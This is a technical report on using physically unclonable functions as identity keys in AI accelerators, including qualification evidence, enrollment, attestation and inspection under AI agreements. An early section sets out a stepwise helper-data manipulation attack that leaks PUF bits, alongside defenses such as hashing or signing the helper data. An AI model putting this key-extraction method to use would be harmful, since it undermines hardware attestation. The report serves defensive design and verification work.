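Fuses keep the helper data with the chip, and nobody can erase a blown fuse. But the 7-fold design needs 3,542 bits of storage, about 14 times as many as a 256-bit key stored directly. QuiddiKey 100 needs 8,000 bits, which would take up half of the 16-kilobit antifuse memory that TSMC built at 5 nanometers. Using the Golay code alone with the syndrome construction reduces the helper data to 242 bits, slightly fewer than the key. Fuses also make re-enrollment difficult because each new set of helper data needs unused fuses.

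An external flash chip has plenty of space and can be rewritten, so an accelerator could refresh its helper data as its PUF cells age. If the accelerator derived its key from the random codeword, refreshing the data would not change the public key that verifiers hold. Replacing the flash chip during a repair would remove the accelerator's identity, so the manufacturer should keep a backup of the helper data. The owner can also overwrite the flash chip at any time, either to disable the identity or to learn the key.

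### Protecting helper data against changes

An attacker who can change the helper data can learn about the PUF by watching whether the key still works. Delvaux and colleagues describe several such attacks. One of them could work as follows on a chip that uses masking and a Golay code and derives its key from the codeword:

1. The attacker flips three helper bits in one block. The decoder sees three errors and can still correct them.
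2. The attacker edits the position map so that the chip reads a discarded cell in place of one that belongs to the key.
3. The chip restarts and tries to sign a message. If it succeeds, the two cells hold the same value. If it fails, they differ, because the swap has added a fourth error.
4. The attacker repeats this with other cells until only two candidates remain for the whole reading, one the inverse of the other.

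Noise would make some restarts misleading, so the attacker would have to repeat each test. An owner who has the accelerator for years could easily do this by restarting it thousands of times.

Storing a hash of the key and the helper data together stops this attack. The chip then rejects any altered helper data, whether or not the decoder could have corrected the errors, so every attempt fails in the same way and reveals nothing. The attacker can't compute a matching hash without the key. A hash of the key alone isn't enough, because the attacker can still learn whether the chip recovered the right key, which is all the attack requires.

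Alternatively, the manufacturer can sign the helper data at the factory. The chip checks the signature before decoding starts, so the decoder never processes altered data with the secret. This also helps against attackers who measure the chip's power use during decoding. Delvaux and colleagues regard signatures as resource-intensive for the small devices they consider, and note that the chip must store the manufacturer's public key where nobody can change it. An accelerator already needs signature checking and a protected key to verify its firmware, so the added overhead would be small. Each new enrollment would need a new signature, so an owner could not re-enroll the chip without the manufacturer's knowledge.

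These defenses are practical, but their security proofs are weaker than those for helper data that an attacker can only read. *Fuzzy Extractors* describes stronger versions meant to stay secure when an attacker changes the helper data. But *Robust Fuzzy Extractors and Helper Data Manipulation Attacks Revisited* finds that the original construction can't correct enough errors for practical PUFs. A designer who uses a simpler check has to analyze it together with the error-correcting code, the position map and every response that an attacker can observe.

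## Licensing and qualification at 5 and 3 nanometers

An accelerator company can design its own PUF, as NVIDIA did for its test chip, or license one as an IP block, a ready-made circuit design for use in another company's chip. Licensing saves most of the design work, but the buyer still has to find out what the supplier has tested. A PUF that is "available" at 3 nanometers may be in thousands of working chips or may never have been manufactured.

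### Soft and hard blocks

A soft block is code that describes the logic for reading the PUF, correcting errors and deriving the key. The customer's design software turns this code into gates for whatever process the chip uses. Synopsys's SRAM PUF works this way. The PUF cells come separately, usually from the foundry's memory compiler. Synopsys says its product works with any foundry and any node because SRAM is available as soon as a foundry releases a process.

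A soft PUF's code is easy to move to a new process, but test results from one process don't apply to another. Simulation can show that the logic is correct, and the foundry tests its SRAM as a memory, but neither measures how the cells behave at power-up. A soft PUF at 3 nanometers can therefore be built entirely from proven parts without anyone having measured it as a PUF.

eMemory's antifuse memory, NeoFuse, is a hard block, which is a finished layout for one process with every transistor and wire in a fixed place. eMemory also sells what it calls a security-enhanced version, which includes its oxide-breakdown PUF, NeoPUF. The high-voltage circuits in these blocks depend on the exact transistors a process offers, so eMemory has to adapt and retest the design for each process, even closely related ones. For example, it made and qualified a separate design for N4P, an improved version of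 N5.

A hard block gives the customer the same layout that the supplier tested on the same process, so its test results are much better evidence about the customer's chip than results from a soft block on a different memory.

An accelerator will probably need antifuse memory or fuses regardless of which PUF it uses. eMemory's customers use NeoFuse to store repair lists for on-chip SRAM, calibration values for sensors and patches for startup code, according to Design & Reuse's *eMemory Recognized with TSMC Open Innovation Platform® (OIP) Partner of the Year*, a company announcement from September 2026. A team already licensing NeoFuse for these purposes could instead license the version that includes a PUF, and the extra work might be modest.

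Suppliers also sell larger bundles. PUFrt, from eMemory's subsidiary PUFsecurity, combines the PUF, antifuse memory and a random number generator. In Design & Reuse's *From Specification to Silicon*, eMemory argues that a team that buys these parts separately has to handle several interfaces and timing requirements, then verify that the parts work together. The argument is plausible, but eMemory has a commercial interest in it and gives no figures for the engineering time saved.

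### From "available" to "shipping"

Designers tape out a chip by sending its finished layout to the foundry for manufacture. Sales material tends not to distinguish this step clearly from the ones before and after it.

| Claim | What it should mean | What a PUF buyer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Available for a node | The supplier will license a design | Has anyone manufactured it? |
| Taped out | The foundry has the layout | Did the chips work? |
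| Working in silicon | Some test chips gave correct results | How many chips, from how many batches? |
| Qualified by the foundry's program | Test chips met the foundry's criteria | Did the tests cover the PUF or only the memory? |
| Design win | A customer chose the block for a product | Has the product reached production? |
| Qualified for cars | The block passed stricter stress tests, or its design process met a safety standard | Which of these, and for how many hours of operation? |
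| Shipping in volume | Customers are buying chips that contain it | Do those chips use the PUF, and how often do keys fail? |

A company can mix up design wins and production even within a single announcement. In September 2026, eMemory described NeoFuse as "production-proven" on TSMC processes from N7 through N3, but later in the same text it listed stable production only on N7 and N6, and design wins on N5, N4 and N3.

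The steps don't always follow the table's order either. When eMemory announced its N3P qualification in June 2025, several customers had already put the memory in N3P designs and were close to mass production. They must have committed to it before the announcement, perhaps because of early test results.

### The tests behind a qualification

TSMC assesses other companies' designs through its TSMC9000 program. None of eMemory's announcements gives the number of chips, batches or test hours behind its qualifications. The usual kinds of test are well known, but they were mostly designed for circuits other than PUFs.

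To test process corners, the foundry deliberately makes some wafers with fast transistors, some with slow ones, and some with one type fast and the other slow. In an SRAM PUF, a shift that affects both halves of a cell equally should change few bits, so this test mainly shows whether noise and bias get worse at the extremes. For an oxide-breakdown PUF, it shows whether the high voltage still breaks exactly one oxide in each pair when the oxide is slightly thicker or thinner than usual.

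Comparing several lots, which are batches of wafers that go through the factory together, reveals drift that the corners may not reproduce. With a PUF, engineers should also compare chips position by position to find cells that tend toward the same value on every chip. Memory qualification doesn't require this check, because a memory only has to return what was written to it.

The **high-temperature operating life** test runs chips hot, and often above their normal voltage, to imitate years of use. In a common industry plan, 77 chips from each of three lots run for 1,000 hours at 125°C, and none may fail. If all 231 pass, the true share of chips that would fail could still be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence, or 1,300 chips in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators.

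Engineers can get much stronger evidence about a PUF from the same chips if they compare every cell and not just the final key. If each of the 231 chips has 16,384 oxide-breakdown cells and no cell changes, then at most about one cell in 1.3 million is bad, again at 95% confidence. At that limit, one 256-bit key in 4,900 would contain a bad cell, or about 20 in the fleet, assuming that bad cells are scattered at random. An error-correcting code could easily correct those errors.

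For an SRAM PUF, the bigger difficulty is that 1,000 hours may not represent much aging. The main kind of wear in SRAM cells is bias temperature instability. Under the formula and parameters that Masoumian and colleagues use for it, 1,000 hours at 125°C is equivalent to about 1,400 hours, or two months, at 75°C. Running the test 10% above the normal voltage would raise this to seven months. Heat speeds up some other kinds of wear more. With the activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts that engineers often assume for them, the same test without extra voltage would represent about two years, while an accelerator might run for five years.

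The data stored during a life test also affects the result. An ordinary memory test keeps writing new patterns, which wears both sides of each cell about equally. An SRAM PUF that holds its power-up values for months could therefore pass a standard life test and still develop far more errors in use than in the test.

In a data retention test, engineers bake unpowered chips, often at around 150°C, and then check whether the stored bits survived. The test is useful for an oxide-breakdown PUF because it shows whether a conducting path can heal. It is nearly irrelevant to an SRAM PUF, whose cells store nothing while the power is off. The bake may even improve its readings, since transistors recover from some wear when no voltage is applied. The fuses or flash memory that hold the helper data still need the test.

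### eMemory's record from N6 to N2

eMemory has the best-documented series of PUF products on TSMC's advanced processes. eMemory (2021) announced in September of that year that the version of NeoFuse with the PUF had qualified on N6, a process in the 7-nanometer family. eMemory (2023) followed with N5 in April, and eMemory (2024) with N4P in January. Design & Reuse lists the announcement for N5A, the automotive version of N5, in July 2024. These releases also mention planned and completed tape-outs, so it is possible to work out roughly how long each qualification took.

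| Process | Version | Test chip taped out | Qualification announced | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N6 | With PUF | Not given | September 2021 | Unknown |
| N5 | With PUF | Not given | April 2023 | Unknown |
| N4P | With PUF | January 2023 | January 2024 | 12 months |
| N5A | With PUF | Planned for April–June 2023 | July 2024 | 12–15 months |
| N3E | Not clear | Planned for April–June 2023 | Not mentioned again | Unknown |
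| N3P | Memory; PUF version unclear | Planned for January–March 2024 | June 2025 | 15–18 months |
| N3C | Memory | By September 2026 | Not yet | Unknown |
| N2P | Memory | By September 2026 | Not yet | Unknown |

These times include any delay between the end of testing and the press release. They also assume that eMemory taped out on its planned dates, and it didn't always meet its schedule. In January 2024 it expected to finish the N5A qualification by the end of March, but the announcement came in July. The N4P design needed no second attempt, according to Lee in eMemory's article *Optimal OTP for Advanced Node and Emerging Applications*, so 12 months may be close to the best case. For N5A, eMemory added backup cells, aging simulations and extra connections for error correction.

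The N4P and N5A versions work from −40 to 150°C, but that is an operating range and not a lifetime.

#### Does the N3P qualification cover the PUF?

The headline and opening of eMemory's June 2025 announcement cover only the memory, which can hold up to 160 kilobits and runs on 0.55 to 0.96 volts. eMemory then introduces the version with the PUF as "built upon this foundation". It says both versions comply with TSMC9000 quality standards, but it makes this claim about the product family in general, in a sentence that also covers microcontrollers and network chips.

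The earlier headlines for N6, N5, N4P and N5A all mentioned the security-enhanced version, but the N3P headline doesn't, which suggests that only the memory had qualified on N3P by then. N4P is therefore the most advanced TSMC performance process for which eMemory has clearly announced a qualified PUF.

The PUF requires the two oxides in each pair to be equally likely to break first, but a memory test doesn't check this. A memory with a slightly lopsided layout could pass every test, even though that layout would bias the PUF's bits.

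There are signs that customers are using the PUF at 3 nanometers anyway. In an August 2026 investor call, eMemory (2026) listed AI server processors, solid-state drives and server memory expansion chips among the uses of its PUF-based security products. Its chairman, Charles Hsu, added that many of these chips use advanced processes such as 3 nanometers. A 3-nanometer version of the PUF therefore probably exists and has at least one licensee. A buyer should ask for the qualification report for that exact version.

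#### How much is in production

On the same call, the finance director, Joseph Hsia, reported that customers had started mass production at 3 nanometers with several hundred wafers. A wafer has room for about 65 chips of 800 square millimeters, so 300 wafers would yield at most 20,000 large accelerators, but far more small controllers. Hsia also said that AI accelerators were among the products entering mass production on advanced processes. He did not specify in either case whether the chips contained the PUF or just the memory.

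PUF-based products brought in 10.9% of eMemory's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and royalties from them were more than 17 times as high as a year earlier. Customers pay royalties on chips they manufacture, so chips with eMemory's PUF are shipping in growing numbers, though from a small base. The company doesn't identify the processes used to make them.

In October 2026, eMemory/PUFsecurity (2026) described PUFrt as approved under S.A.F.E., a program run by the Open Compute Project, an industry group, in which outside reviewers examine the security of data center hardware. The approval should reassure a buyer about the design's resistance to attack, but the review does not test how oxides break down on a particular process.

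#### The move to 2 nanometers

An accelerator project that starts now may well use TSMC's 2-nanometer process (N2). N2 has had four times as many customer tape-outs as the 3-nanometer process had at the same stage, according to Wang (2026), *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*.

eMemory is not ready for these customers yet. In September 2025, Design & Reuse carried its announcement that work on N2P was under way. A year later it had taped out a test chip on N2P and begun development for N2 itself. If N2P takes 12 to 18 months from tape-out to qualification, as the earlier processes did, the memory should qualify by about March 2028 at the latest. Hsu told investors that the company is also developing its PUF-based products for 2 nanometers, but he gave no date.

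A soft block has an advantage here. SRAM is available on N2 today, so a designer can include an SRAM PUF without waiting for a layout. But no one seems to have published data on the power-up behavior of the nanosheet cells it would rely on.

### Synopsys's SRAM PUF

Synopsys acquired its SRAM PUF when it bought Intrinsic ID in 2024. The product has a longer history and more certificates than eMemory's. Synopsys describes it as proven in hundreds of millions of devices, including ones certified for payment cards and government use. This is good evidence that the error correction works and that keys can last for years in ordinary products. It is weaker evidence about accelerators, because Synopsys doesn't break the total down by manufacturing process, and the large markets for such devices mostly use much older processes.

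The certificates cover several different things:

- PSA Certified Level 3 and SESIP Level 3 are security evaluations. They certify substantial protection against attacks on both software and hardware.
- ISO 26262 is the safety standard for electronics in cars. The automotive version of the PUF meets level B for random hardware faults and level D, the strictest, for mistakes in the design process.
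- ISO/SAE 21434 covers how a car supplier manages cybersecurity during development and afterwards.
- "FIPS 140-3 ready" refers to the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. "Ready" means that the block should not prevent a product from passing. The finished product still has to go through validation.

None of these certificates measures bit errors at 5 or 3 nanometers. The automotive ones are especially easy to confuse with eMemory's N5A qualification. eMemory tested one layout on one automotive process, while the safety certificate for Synopsys's product mainly covers whether the design detects and handles faults. A carmaker would want both kinds of evidence, but an accelerator maker would learn more about the lifetime of its keys from stress tests on silicon.

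Synopsys does not name a 5- or 3-nanometer chip that uses the PUF on its product page. It may well have customers at those nodes, since chip makers often keep the details of their security circuits confidential, and it may share measurements under a nondisclosure agreement. The most advanced SRAM PUF measurements available to the public are still those from the 7-nanometer Xilinx chip. On public evidence, eMemory is ahead at 5 nanometers because it has a qualified product, but neither supplier has published error rates or entropy measurements at that node.

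Samsung could be another source because it runs its own foundry and designs PUFs. Its published work includes the 28-nanometer PUF for cars and the 3-nanometer test chip, but the test chip is not a licensed product, and an outside customer would have to ask whether Samsung offers either design. Using Samsung's PUF would also tie the accelerator to Samsung's process, just as eMemory's TSMC layouts would tie it to TSMC's. Only a soft block lets a company move an accelerator between foundries and keep the same PUF logic.

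### ISO/IEC 20897 and what compliance shows

ISO/IEC 20897, the international standard for PUFs, has one part on security requirements and another on testing. Synopsys reports positive results for five properties:

| Property | What it means | How an evaluator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Steadiness | A chip gives nearly the same output each time | Repeated readings, ideally hot, cold and after aging |
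| Randomness | Nobody can predict the bits of a chip | Statistics on the bits, plus analysis of the circuit |
| Uniqueness | Different chips give different outputs | Comparison of many chips |
| Tamper resistance | Probing or altering the PUF doesn't reveal or control its output | Attempted attacks and analysis of the design |
| Physical unclonability | Nobody can manufacture a second chip with the same output | Mainly an argument about the manufacturing process |

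The requirements depend on what the PUF is for. Synopsys tested its product for generating security parameters such as keys, which is also how an accelerator would use it. Statistics on normal chips can't show that a copy is impossible, so an evaluation needs the design review that the standard calls for. It also needs the standard's statistics, because a design review can't show whether a given memory has an error rate of 5% or 15%.

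Synopsys did this testing itself and will send its report to anyone who contacts the company. It concludes only that the product "can meet" the requirements in "a representative SRAM PUF implementation". Since the block is soft, a customer's implementation will use a different memory. If a 3-nanometer memory had twice the errors and half the entropy of the tested one, the code would still be identical, and Synopsys could market it under the same compliance claim.

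A vendor's own report is still useful. It shows which tests the vendor considers relevant and, if it includes the data, lets the customer check the sample size, temperatures and process. It also gives the customer a procedure to repeat on its own chips. An independent laboratory would remove the vendor's conflict of interest, but if it tested the same representative memory, the more basic problem would remain: the results may not apply to the customer's chips.

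Compliance also does not establish how often keys will fail in a large fleet, because a test on a few dozen chips could miss the unusual ones that cause most failures. A government that wanted to rely on these keys would have to ask for data on how key reliability varies across chips and lots, as well as a certificate.

### What a PUF would add to the project

Neither eMemory nor Synopsys publishes a price list. eMemory charges a license fee for each project and then royalties on production. Royalties made up 60.8% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. According to Hsia, the fee for a project on an advanced process is several times the average, and such projects account for more than half of license income.

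eMemory's results allow a very rough estimate of the fee. Licensing brought in about 430 million Taiwan dollars in the quarter, and customers taped out 156 products. Dividing one by the other gives 2.8 million Taiwan dollars, or roughly 90,000 US dollars, for each tape-out. A fee several times higher would be a few hundred thousand US dollars. The true figure could be quite different, because customers don't necessarily pay in the quarter when they tape out, and the total covers all of eMemory's products and not just the PUF. But even a fee ten times as large would be small next to the cost of developing a 3-nanometer accelerator.

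The royalty rate is not public either. Hsia expects rising foundry prices to increase royalties, which suggests that eMemory charges a share of the wafer price. If so, the accelerator maker would pay royalties on the whole wafer even though the PUF covers a tiny part of each chip, so royalties could exceed the license fee in a large production run.

A PUF must be enrolled and checked on the factory tester. There are no public figures for how long this takes with either commercial product. Deriving a key and masking cells can each take just a few milliseconds, so the added time is probably negligible unless the maker chooses a burn-in of several minutes.

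The effect on the schedule depends mostly on whether the supplier has already qualified the exact block on the exact process. If so, as with eMemory's PUF on N4P, the team only has to integrate it. If the supplier has just taped out a test chip, the wait will probably be 12 to 18 months, based on the record above. A team can avoid the wait by designing the block in before it qualifies, as eMemory's N3P customers apparently did, and accepting the risk that the supplier will find a problem.

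With an SRAM PUF, the accelerator company doesn't have to wait for a layout, but it has to do more of the testing. The cheapest time to test is during the accelerator's own life test, on chips that the company would be stressing anyway. A 1,000-hour test takes six weeks, and a longer one with realistic stored values could take 18 weeks, as the tests at 14 nanometers did. The results would arrive too late to change the first version of the chip. The company could make a separate test chip earlier, though there seems to be no public figure for the cost, or it could include enough spare SRAM and a strong enough decoder to cope with a bad result. It could also include ordinary fuses for a stored key and choose between the PUF and the fuses after seeing the measurements.

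## Building a PUF into an accelerator and relying on it

A PUF gives an accelerator a secret, but other people need a reason to accept that secret as the chip's identity. Most of the work of providing that reason happens in factories, as each die (the piece of silicon cut from a wafer) passes between companies on its way to a data center. Two research processors, both far simpler than an accelerator, show ways to do much of this work. *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor* (Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas, 2018) describes one built on an FPGA. *Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT* (Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) describes another for small connected devices.

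| Step | What can go wrong | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Test the PUF on the wafer | A weak PUF passes, or the tester keeps the raw bits | The test operator |
| Enroll it | The random numbers are predictable, or someone enrolls the die again | The designer and the factory |
| Lock the test access | A port stays open | The factory |
| Derive a signing key | The startup code has a bug or leaks the key | The designer |
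| Certify the public key | The key came from something other than an accelerator | The factory and the certificate authority |
| Package the die | Someone diverts dies, or heat changes the PUF cells | The packaging company |
| Reconstruct the key at boot | The reading has too many errors, or the owner has altered the helper data | Nobody new |
| Sign an attestation | An attacker has extracted the key | Whoever wrote the approved firmware |

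### From wafer test to a locked chip

At wafer test, a machine touches fine metal probes to each die and powers it up for the first time. The die can read its PUF several times, count the unstable bits and the bits that read 1, and report only these totals. It should not send the raw bits to the tester, because anyone who has them and the helper data can calculate the key, and a factory may keep its test logs for years. Engineers who need raw bits to look for stripes and other patterns can read them from a sample of dies and then destroy those dies.

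Lebedev and colleagues enroll their processor's PUF, a set of 256 or 512 pairs of ring oscillators, as follows:

1. The chip generates a random 128-bit secret, *s*.
2. It reads the PUF, which gives one bit per pair. Call this string *e*.
3. It calculates *b* = *As* + *e*, where *A* is a fixed public table of random bits and addition means XOR. It exports *b* as helper data.
4. It hashes *s* and uses the result to create a private and a public key.

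Cryptographers believe that recovering *s* from *A* and *b* is hard without knowing *e*. The chip has an advantage because it can take a new reading and measure the gap between the speeds in each pair. It keeps 128 bits from the pairs with the widest gaps, because those bits are the least likely to have changed, and solves 128 equations for the 128 bits of *s*. Only about 29% of random sets of 128 such equations have a unique solution, so the chip needs about 3.5 attempts on average.

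The secret in this design comes from a random number generator, and the PUF only hides it. If the generator were predictable, an attacker could guess the key however good the PUF was. The code-offset method has the same weakness because anyone who can guess the random codeword can work out the PUF reading from the helper data. The syndrome construction avoids this weakness because it uses no random numbers at enrollment.

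Lebedev and colleagues warn that enrolling the same chip repeatedly could also weaken the secrecy of the reading. Their design therefore needs a fuse, even though it avoids storing any secret. The startup code enrolls the PUF only if the fuse is intact, then waits for the manufacturer to blow it before choosing the secret.

The factory should close every test path to the PUF before enrollment, so that the key never exists while a test path can reach it. It can leave the other test ports open until the chip has passed its final tests. If a customer later returns a faulty accelerator and engineers need to reopen a test path to the PUF, the chip should first permanently disable its identity.

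A verifier can't see whether the factory closed the ports, but the chip could report it. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a certificate for the BlueField-3, a network processor, that contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware the chip loads. If an accelerator included the values of its lock fuses in such a hash, a verifier could reject any chip whose ports were still open.

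### Certification and packaging

The factory's tester reads an accelerator's public key from the die and sends it to a signing server, which returns a certificate. A dishonest employee who submitted some other key could get a certificate for an accelerator that doesn't exist.

NVIDIA splits this authority for its network switches. A root authority certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters. The intermediate authority certifies a provisioning authority at each factory, which certifies the devices. NVIDIA can revoke a misbehaving factory's authority without affecting the other factories, but every genuine device from that factory would then need a new certificate.

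Under an international agreement, inspectors could compare the number of certificates with the number of working dies. If a factory processed 1,000 wafers with 65 large dies each and 60% of the dies worked, it should issue 39,000 certificates. If it issued 39,500, it would have to explain the extra 500.

Scrap dies make this check less reliable, because a die with broken arithmetic units can still have a working PUF. A dishonest factory could certify a scrap die in place of a good one and divert the good one, and the totals would still match. Issuing the certificate after packaging is safer, because a witness can then watch the finished accelerator run a demanding calculation and sign a message.

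Enrolling the PUF after packaging should also make the key more reliable. Soldering heats the die to around 250°C, and the finished package puts mechanical stress on the silicon, so some nearly balanced cells may change their values. But waiting leaves the die without an identity while it travels from the wafer factory to the packaging plant. A separate group of SRAM cells could identify it during this time. Synopsys says 0.2 kilobytes is enough to recognize a die from the earliest moment in production. The factory could read these cells at wafer test and leave the cells for the key untouched until after packaging.

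### From power-up to a signed report

An accelerator can't let all its firmware use the identity key, because a single bug could then leak it. Lebedev and colleagues confine the key to a short program in read-only memory, which runs before anything else at each reset:

1. The program reconstructs the device's private key and switches off access to the PUF until the next reset.
2. It hashes the firmware that will run next.
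3. It combines the private key with this hash to derive a second key pair.
4. It uses the device key to sign a certificate that contains the firmware's hash and the second public key.
5. It erases the device key and the memory it worked in, and then starts the firmware.

The firmware uses the second key to answer the verifier's challenges. Malicious firmware gets a different key, and its certificate contains a hash that the verifier won't recognize. Even if this firmware publishes its key, the device key remains secret.

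An industry standard called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) works similarly. As Sisinni and colleagues describe it, a chip calculates Hash(*U* ‖ Hash(firmware)), where *U* is a secret unique to the device and ‖ joins two strings. Each layer of software repeats the process for the next. Sisinni and colleagues derive *U* from a PUF and extend the chain to the main system's firmware and to isolated programs. This adds less than 1% to boot time.

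A registry of accelerators needs a key that never changes, but a key derived from a firmware hash changes with every firmware update. An accelerator should therefore derive its permanent identity key from the PUF alone, as Lebedev and colleagues do, and use that key to certify a new key for each firmware version.

These changing keys also limit the damage from some attacks. The device key exists only briefly at startup, but the firmware's key may stay in memory for months, so it is the easier target for someone probing a running chip. A thief who gets it can sign as that accelerator only for as long as the verifier accepts that firmware version. But nobody can fix a bug in the startup program after manufacture, because the program is part of the silicon. Lebedev and colleagues assume that it has no bugs.

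### Packages with several dies

Many accelerators combine several dies in one package. NVIDIA's B200 has two compute dies, and AMD's MI300X has eight, plus four for input and output. Both also have stacks of memory dies.

One PUF is enough to give the whole package an identity, but its location affects what an attacker gains by moving it. If the PUF is on a small support die, an attacker who can remove that die might use it to sign messages in a declared data center while the compute dies work somewhere else with a replacement support die. Removing a die intact from a modern package is difficult, but a state laboratory might manage it. If the PUF is on a compute die, the attacker has to give up that die's computing power to move the identity.

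Synopsys, which has an interest in selling PUFs for every die, describes several levels of protection. The simplest is the 0.2-kilobyte identifier, which can expose ordinary counterfeits, but a state could defeat it with a malicious die that records a genuine identifier and replays it. A stronger method gives the dies secret keys known only inside the package, so they can authenticate each other and encrypt the data between them. The strongest gives every die its own certificate, which an outsider can also check.

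For an AI agreement, the compute dies matter most. Each should have its own key and stay disabled until it has authenticated the die that holds the package's identity. The keys could come from PUFs or fuses. If all the compute dies share a design, adding a PUF to that design puts one in every compute die. The memory dies usually come from other companies and can't do much computing on their own, so they need an identity less.

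More PUFs also mean more failures. Suppose a package has 12 PUFs, each with a key failure rate of one in a billion per start, and can't start if any of them fails. If a million accelerators each restarted 60 times, the expected number of failures would be 0.72, compared with 0.06 for packages with one PUF. Most of this increase could be avoided by keeping a PUF on only one die and storing the other dies' pairing keys in fuses.

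### What current accelerators document

In the clearest public account of an accelerator's device key, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) writes that NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each GPU, keeps the public key and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. This suggests that copies exist outside the chip for a time, so customers have to trust that NVIDIA destroyed them.

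The H100 uses its identity key in much the same way as Lebedev and colleagues' processor. At each full reset, the GPU generates an attestation key and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. It then signs its reports with the attestation key. NVIDIA could therefore replace the fused identity key with one from a PUF without changing how a verifier checks the reports.

Other NVIDIA documents are less informative about PUFs. The company's switches keep their attestation key in a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip. The BlueField-3 has DICE-style certificates, which work equally well whether the underlying secret comes from fuses or a PUF. NVIDIA lists confidential computing, the feature that uses attestation, as generally available on the newer B200, but that doesn't show where the B200 keeps its key.

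An inspector would need documentation for each accelerator model, because AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Intel and Huawei may store keys differently from NVIDIA's H100. Even for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes a lack of public specifications and pieces together the confidential computing system from scattered sources. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* likewise calls it proprietary and difficult to inspect. Scher and Thiergart think it is unclear how well the H100 protects its key and that existing AI chips are probably not secure against the most capable states.

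Some other large chips already contain PUFs. Lebedev and colleagues cite FPGAs from Xilinx and Intel that use PUFs to generate encryption keys. eMemory says AI server processors use its PUF-based products, but it doesn't name the processors or say whether they sign attestations with a PUF key.

### A PUF or a fused random key

Instead of using a PUF, a chipmaker can burn in a key from outside, as NVIDIA appears to do on the H100, or have the chip burn in its own random key. A chip can also combine a PUF with a fused key.

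| Source of the key | Copy outside the chip at the factory | Secret in an unpowered chip | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory burns in a key | Yes, for a time | In the fuses | Little or none |
| Chip burns in its own random key | No | In the fuses | Little or none |
| PUF | No | Only as physical variation | Usually needed |
| PUF and fused key combined | No, if the chip makes both | An attacker needs both parts | Usually needed |

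A chip that burns a random key into its own fuses avoids key injection just as a PUF does, so the PUF's main advantage is that it protects an unpowered chip. The value of that protection depends on the attacker. A thief may not be able to start a stolen accelerator properly. But under an AI agreement, the suspected attacker is the owner, who can switch the accelerator on at any time and attack it while the key is in use. Replacing the fuses with a PUF adds little security if that attack is easier than reading them, but it would add a lot if the designer has protected the running chip so well that the fuses could be the weakest point.

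A PUF's output is noisy, so the chip needs helper data, a decoder and more factory testing, while a fused key gives the same value each time with little or no correction. The chip also still needs fuses to lock enrollment and prevent firmware rollback. Key failures are more serious under an agreement than in ordinary use, because an accelerator that loses its key looks, from a distance, like one that somebody has removed. Each failure could therefore lead to an inspection.

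A fused key is also easier to replace after a leak. If the factory kept a PUF's raw bits and they leaked, enrolling the same cells again would not help, because the attacker could calculate the new key from the old bits and the new helper data. A chip with spare fuses could generate an unrelated key.

Combining a PUF with a fused secret looks best for an accelerator if the PUF is reliable enough. The chip could hash a PUF key with a random secret stored in its fuses, so an attacker would have to extract both, but losing either one would destroy the chip's identity. Lebedev and colleagues mention Intel patents that also combine a PUF with a fused key.

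### An off-switch that needs no secret

Not every security feature on an accelerator needs a device key. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip, each controlling some essential operation. A block works in four steps:

1. At power-up, its usage allowance is zero, so it blocks the operation.
2. It generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to whoever authorizes the chip's use.
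3. The authorizer signs a license for that number with a private key kept elsewhere.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, and increases the allowance. Each operation then uses up some of it.

A license works only for the random number it was issued for, so the owner can't reuse it. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The chip contains only the public key, so stealing information from it would not help an attacker. The attacker would instead have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and repeat this on every chip.

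The off-switch does not need a secret because it only checks signatures, which anyone can do with a public key. For attestation, the chip has to sign a report, which requires a secret. If an accelerator could produce a valid report from public information alone, any other computer could too.

This difference limits what a verifier can learn from an off-switch. The authorizer could cap the number of working accelerators by limiting the licenses it issues. But it could not tell whether a random number came from an accelerator in a declared data center or from a smuggled one whose owner had forwarded the request. To find out, it would need the accelerator to sign the request with a device key derived from a PUF or stored in fuses.

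Petrie also describes a backup block that uses no cryptography, in case someone breaks the signature algorithm. The block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 licenses, roughly five years' worth, up to half the bits would be public. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 bits per license, which could take a year at one guess per second.

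Petrie stores the bits in antifuses for simplicity but notes that a PUF could supply them. A PUF would be an awkward fit because, at a bit error rate of 5%, all 50 bits would match only 8% of the time, so the block would have to mask unstable cells or tolerate some errors. The factory would also have to send the PUF's raw bits to the authorizer, which a PUF for attestation has to avoid.

### What a rival state can conclude

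Suppose one country lets another send challenges to its accelerators. A valid signature shows that the signer has a private key the factory certified for a particular die. If the factory certified the key honestly and nobody has extracted it, the signer must be that die. The second country can then check each month that the same accelerators respond, and inspectors can match the chips in a rack against the registry.

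But none of this shows that the chip contains a real PUF. A dishonest manufacturer could replace the PUF with a circuit that calculates each key from the chip's serial number and a master secret. The keys would differ from chip to chip, never contain an error and pass every statistical test, yet the manufacturer could recalculate them and sign as any accelerator it had sold.

Inspectors would have to look inside the chip to detect this. Scher and Thiergart suggest that experts from each country review the design and check that a few randomly selected chips match it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes comparing a scanned layout with the original design code as an unsolved research problem, and counts untrusted suppliers among the severe challenges for on-chip verification. Petrie and Aarne point out that if security circuits are on the main die, all chips made with the same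 masks contain them. Inspectors could therefore learn a lot about the other chips from a few samples, if they could examine those samples reliably and knew that the factory had no second set of masks.

A signature also can't prove that a chip was enrolled properly. The factory might have logged the raw PUF bits, enrolled a die more than once or certified a scrap die. Lebedev and colleagues assume an "honest but curious" manufacturer, meaning one that builds the chip correctly but may try to learn the keys. A rival state would have to consider that the manufacturer might cheat at every step. Its inspectors could watch future enrollments, but they couldn't confirm that nobody had kept a copy of the secret from a chip enrolled earlier.

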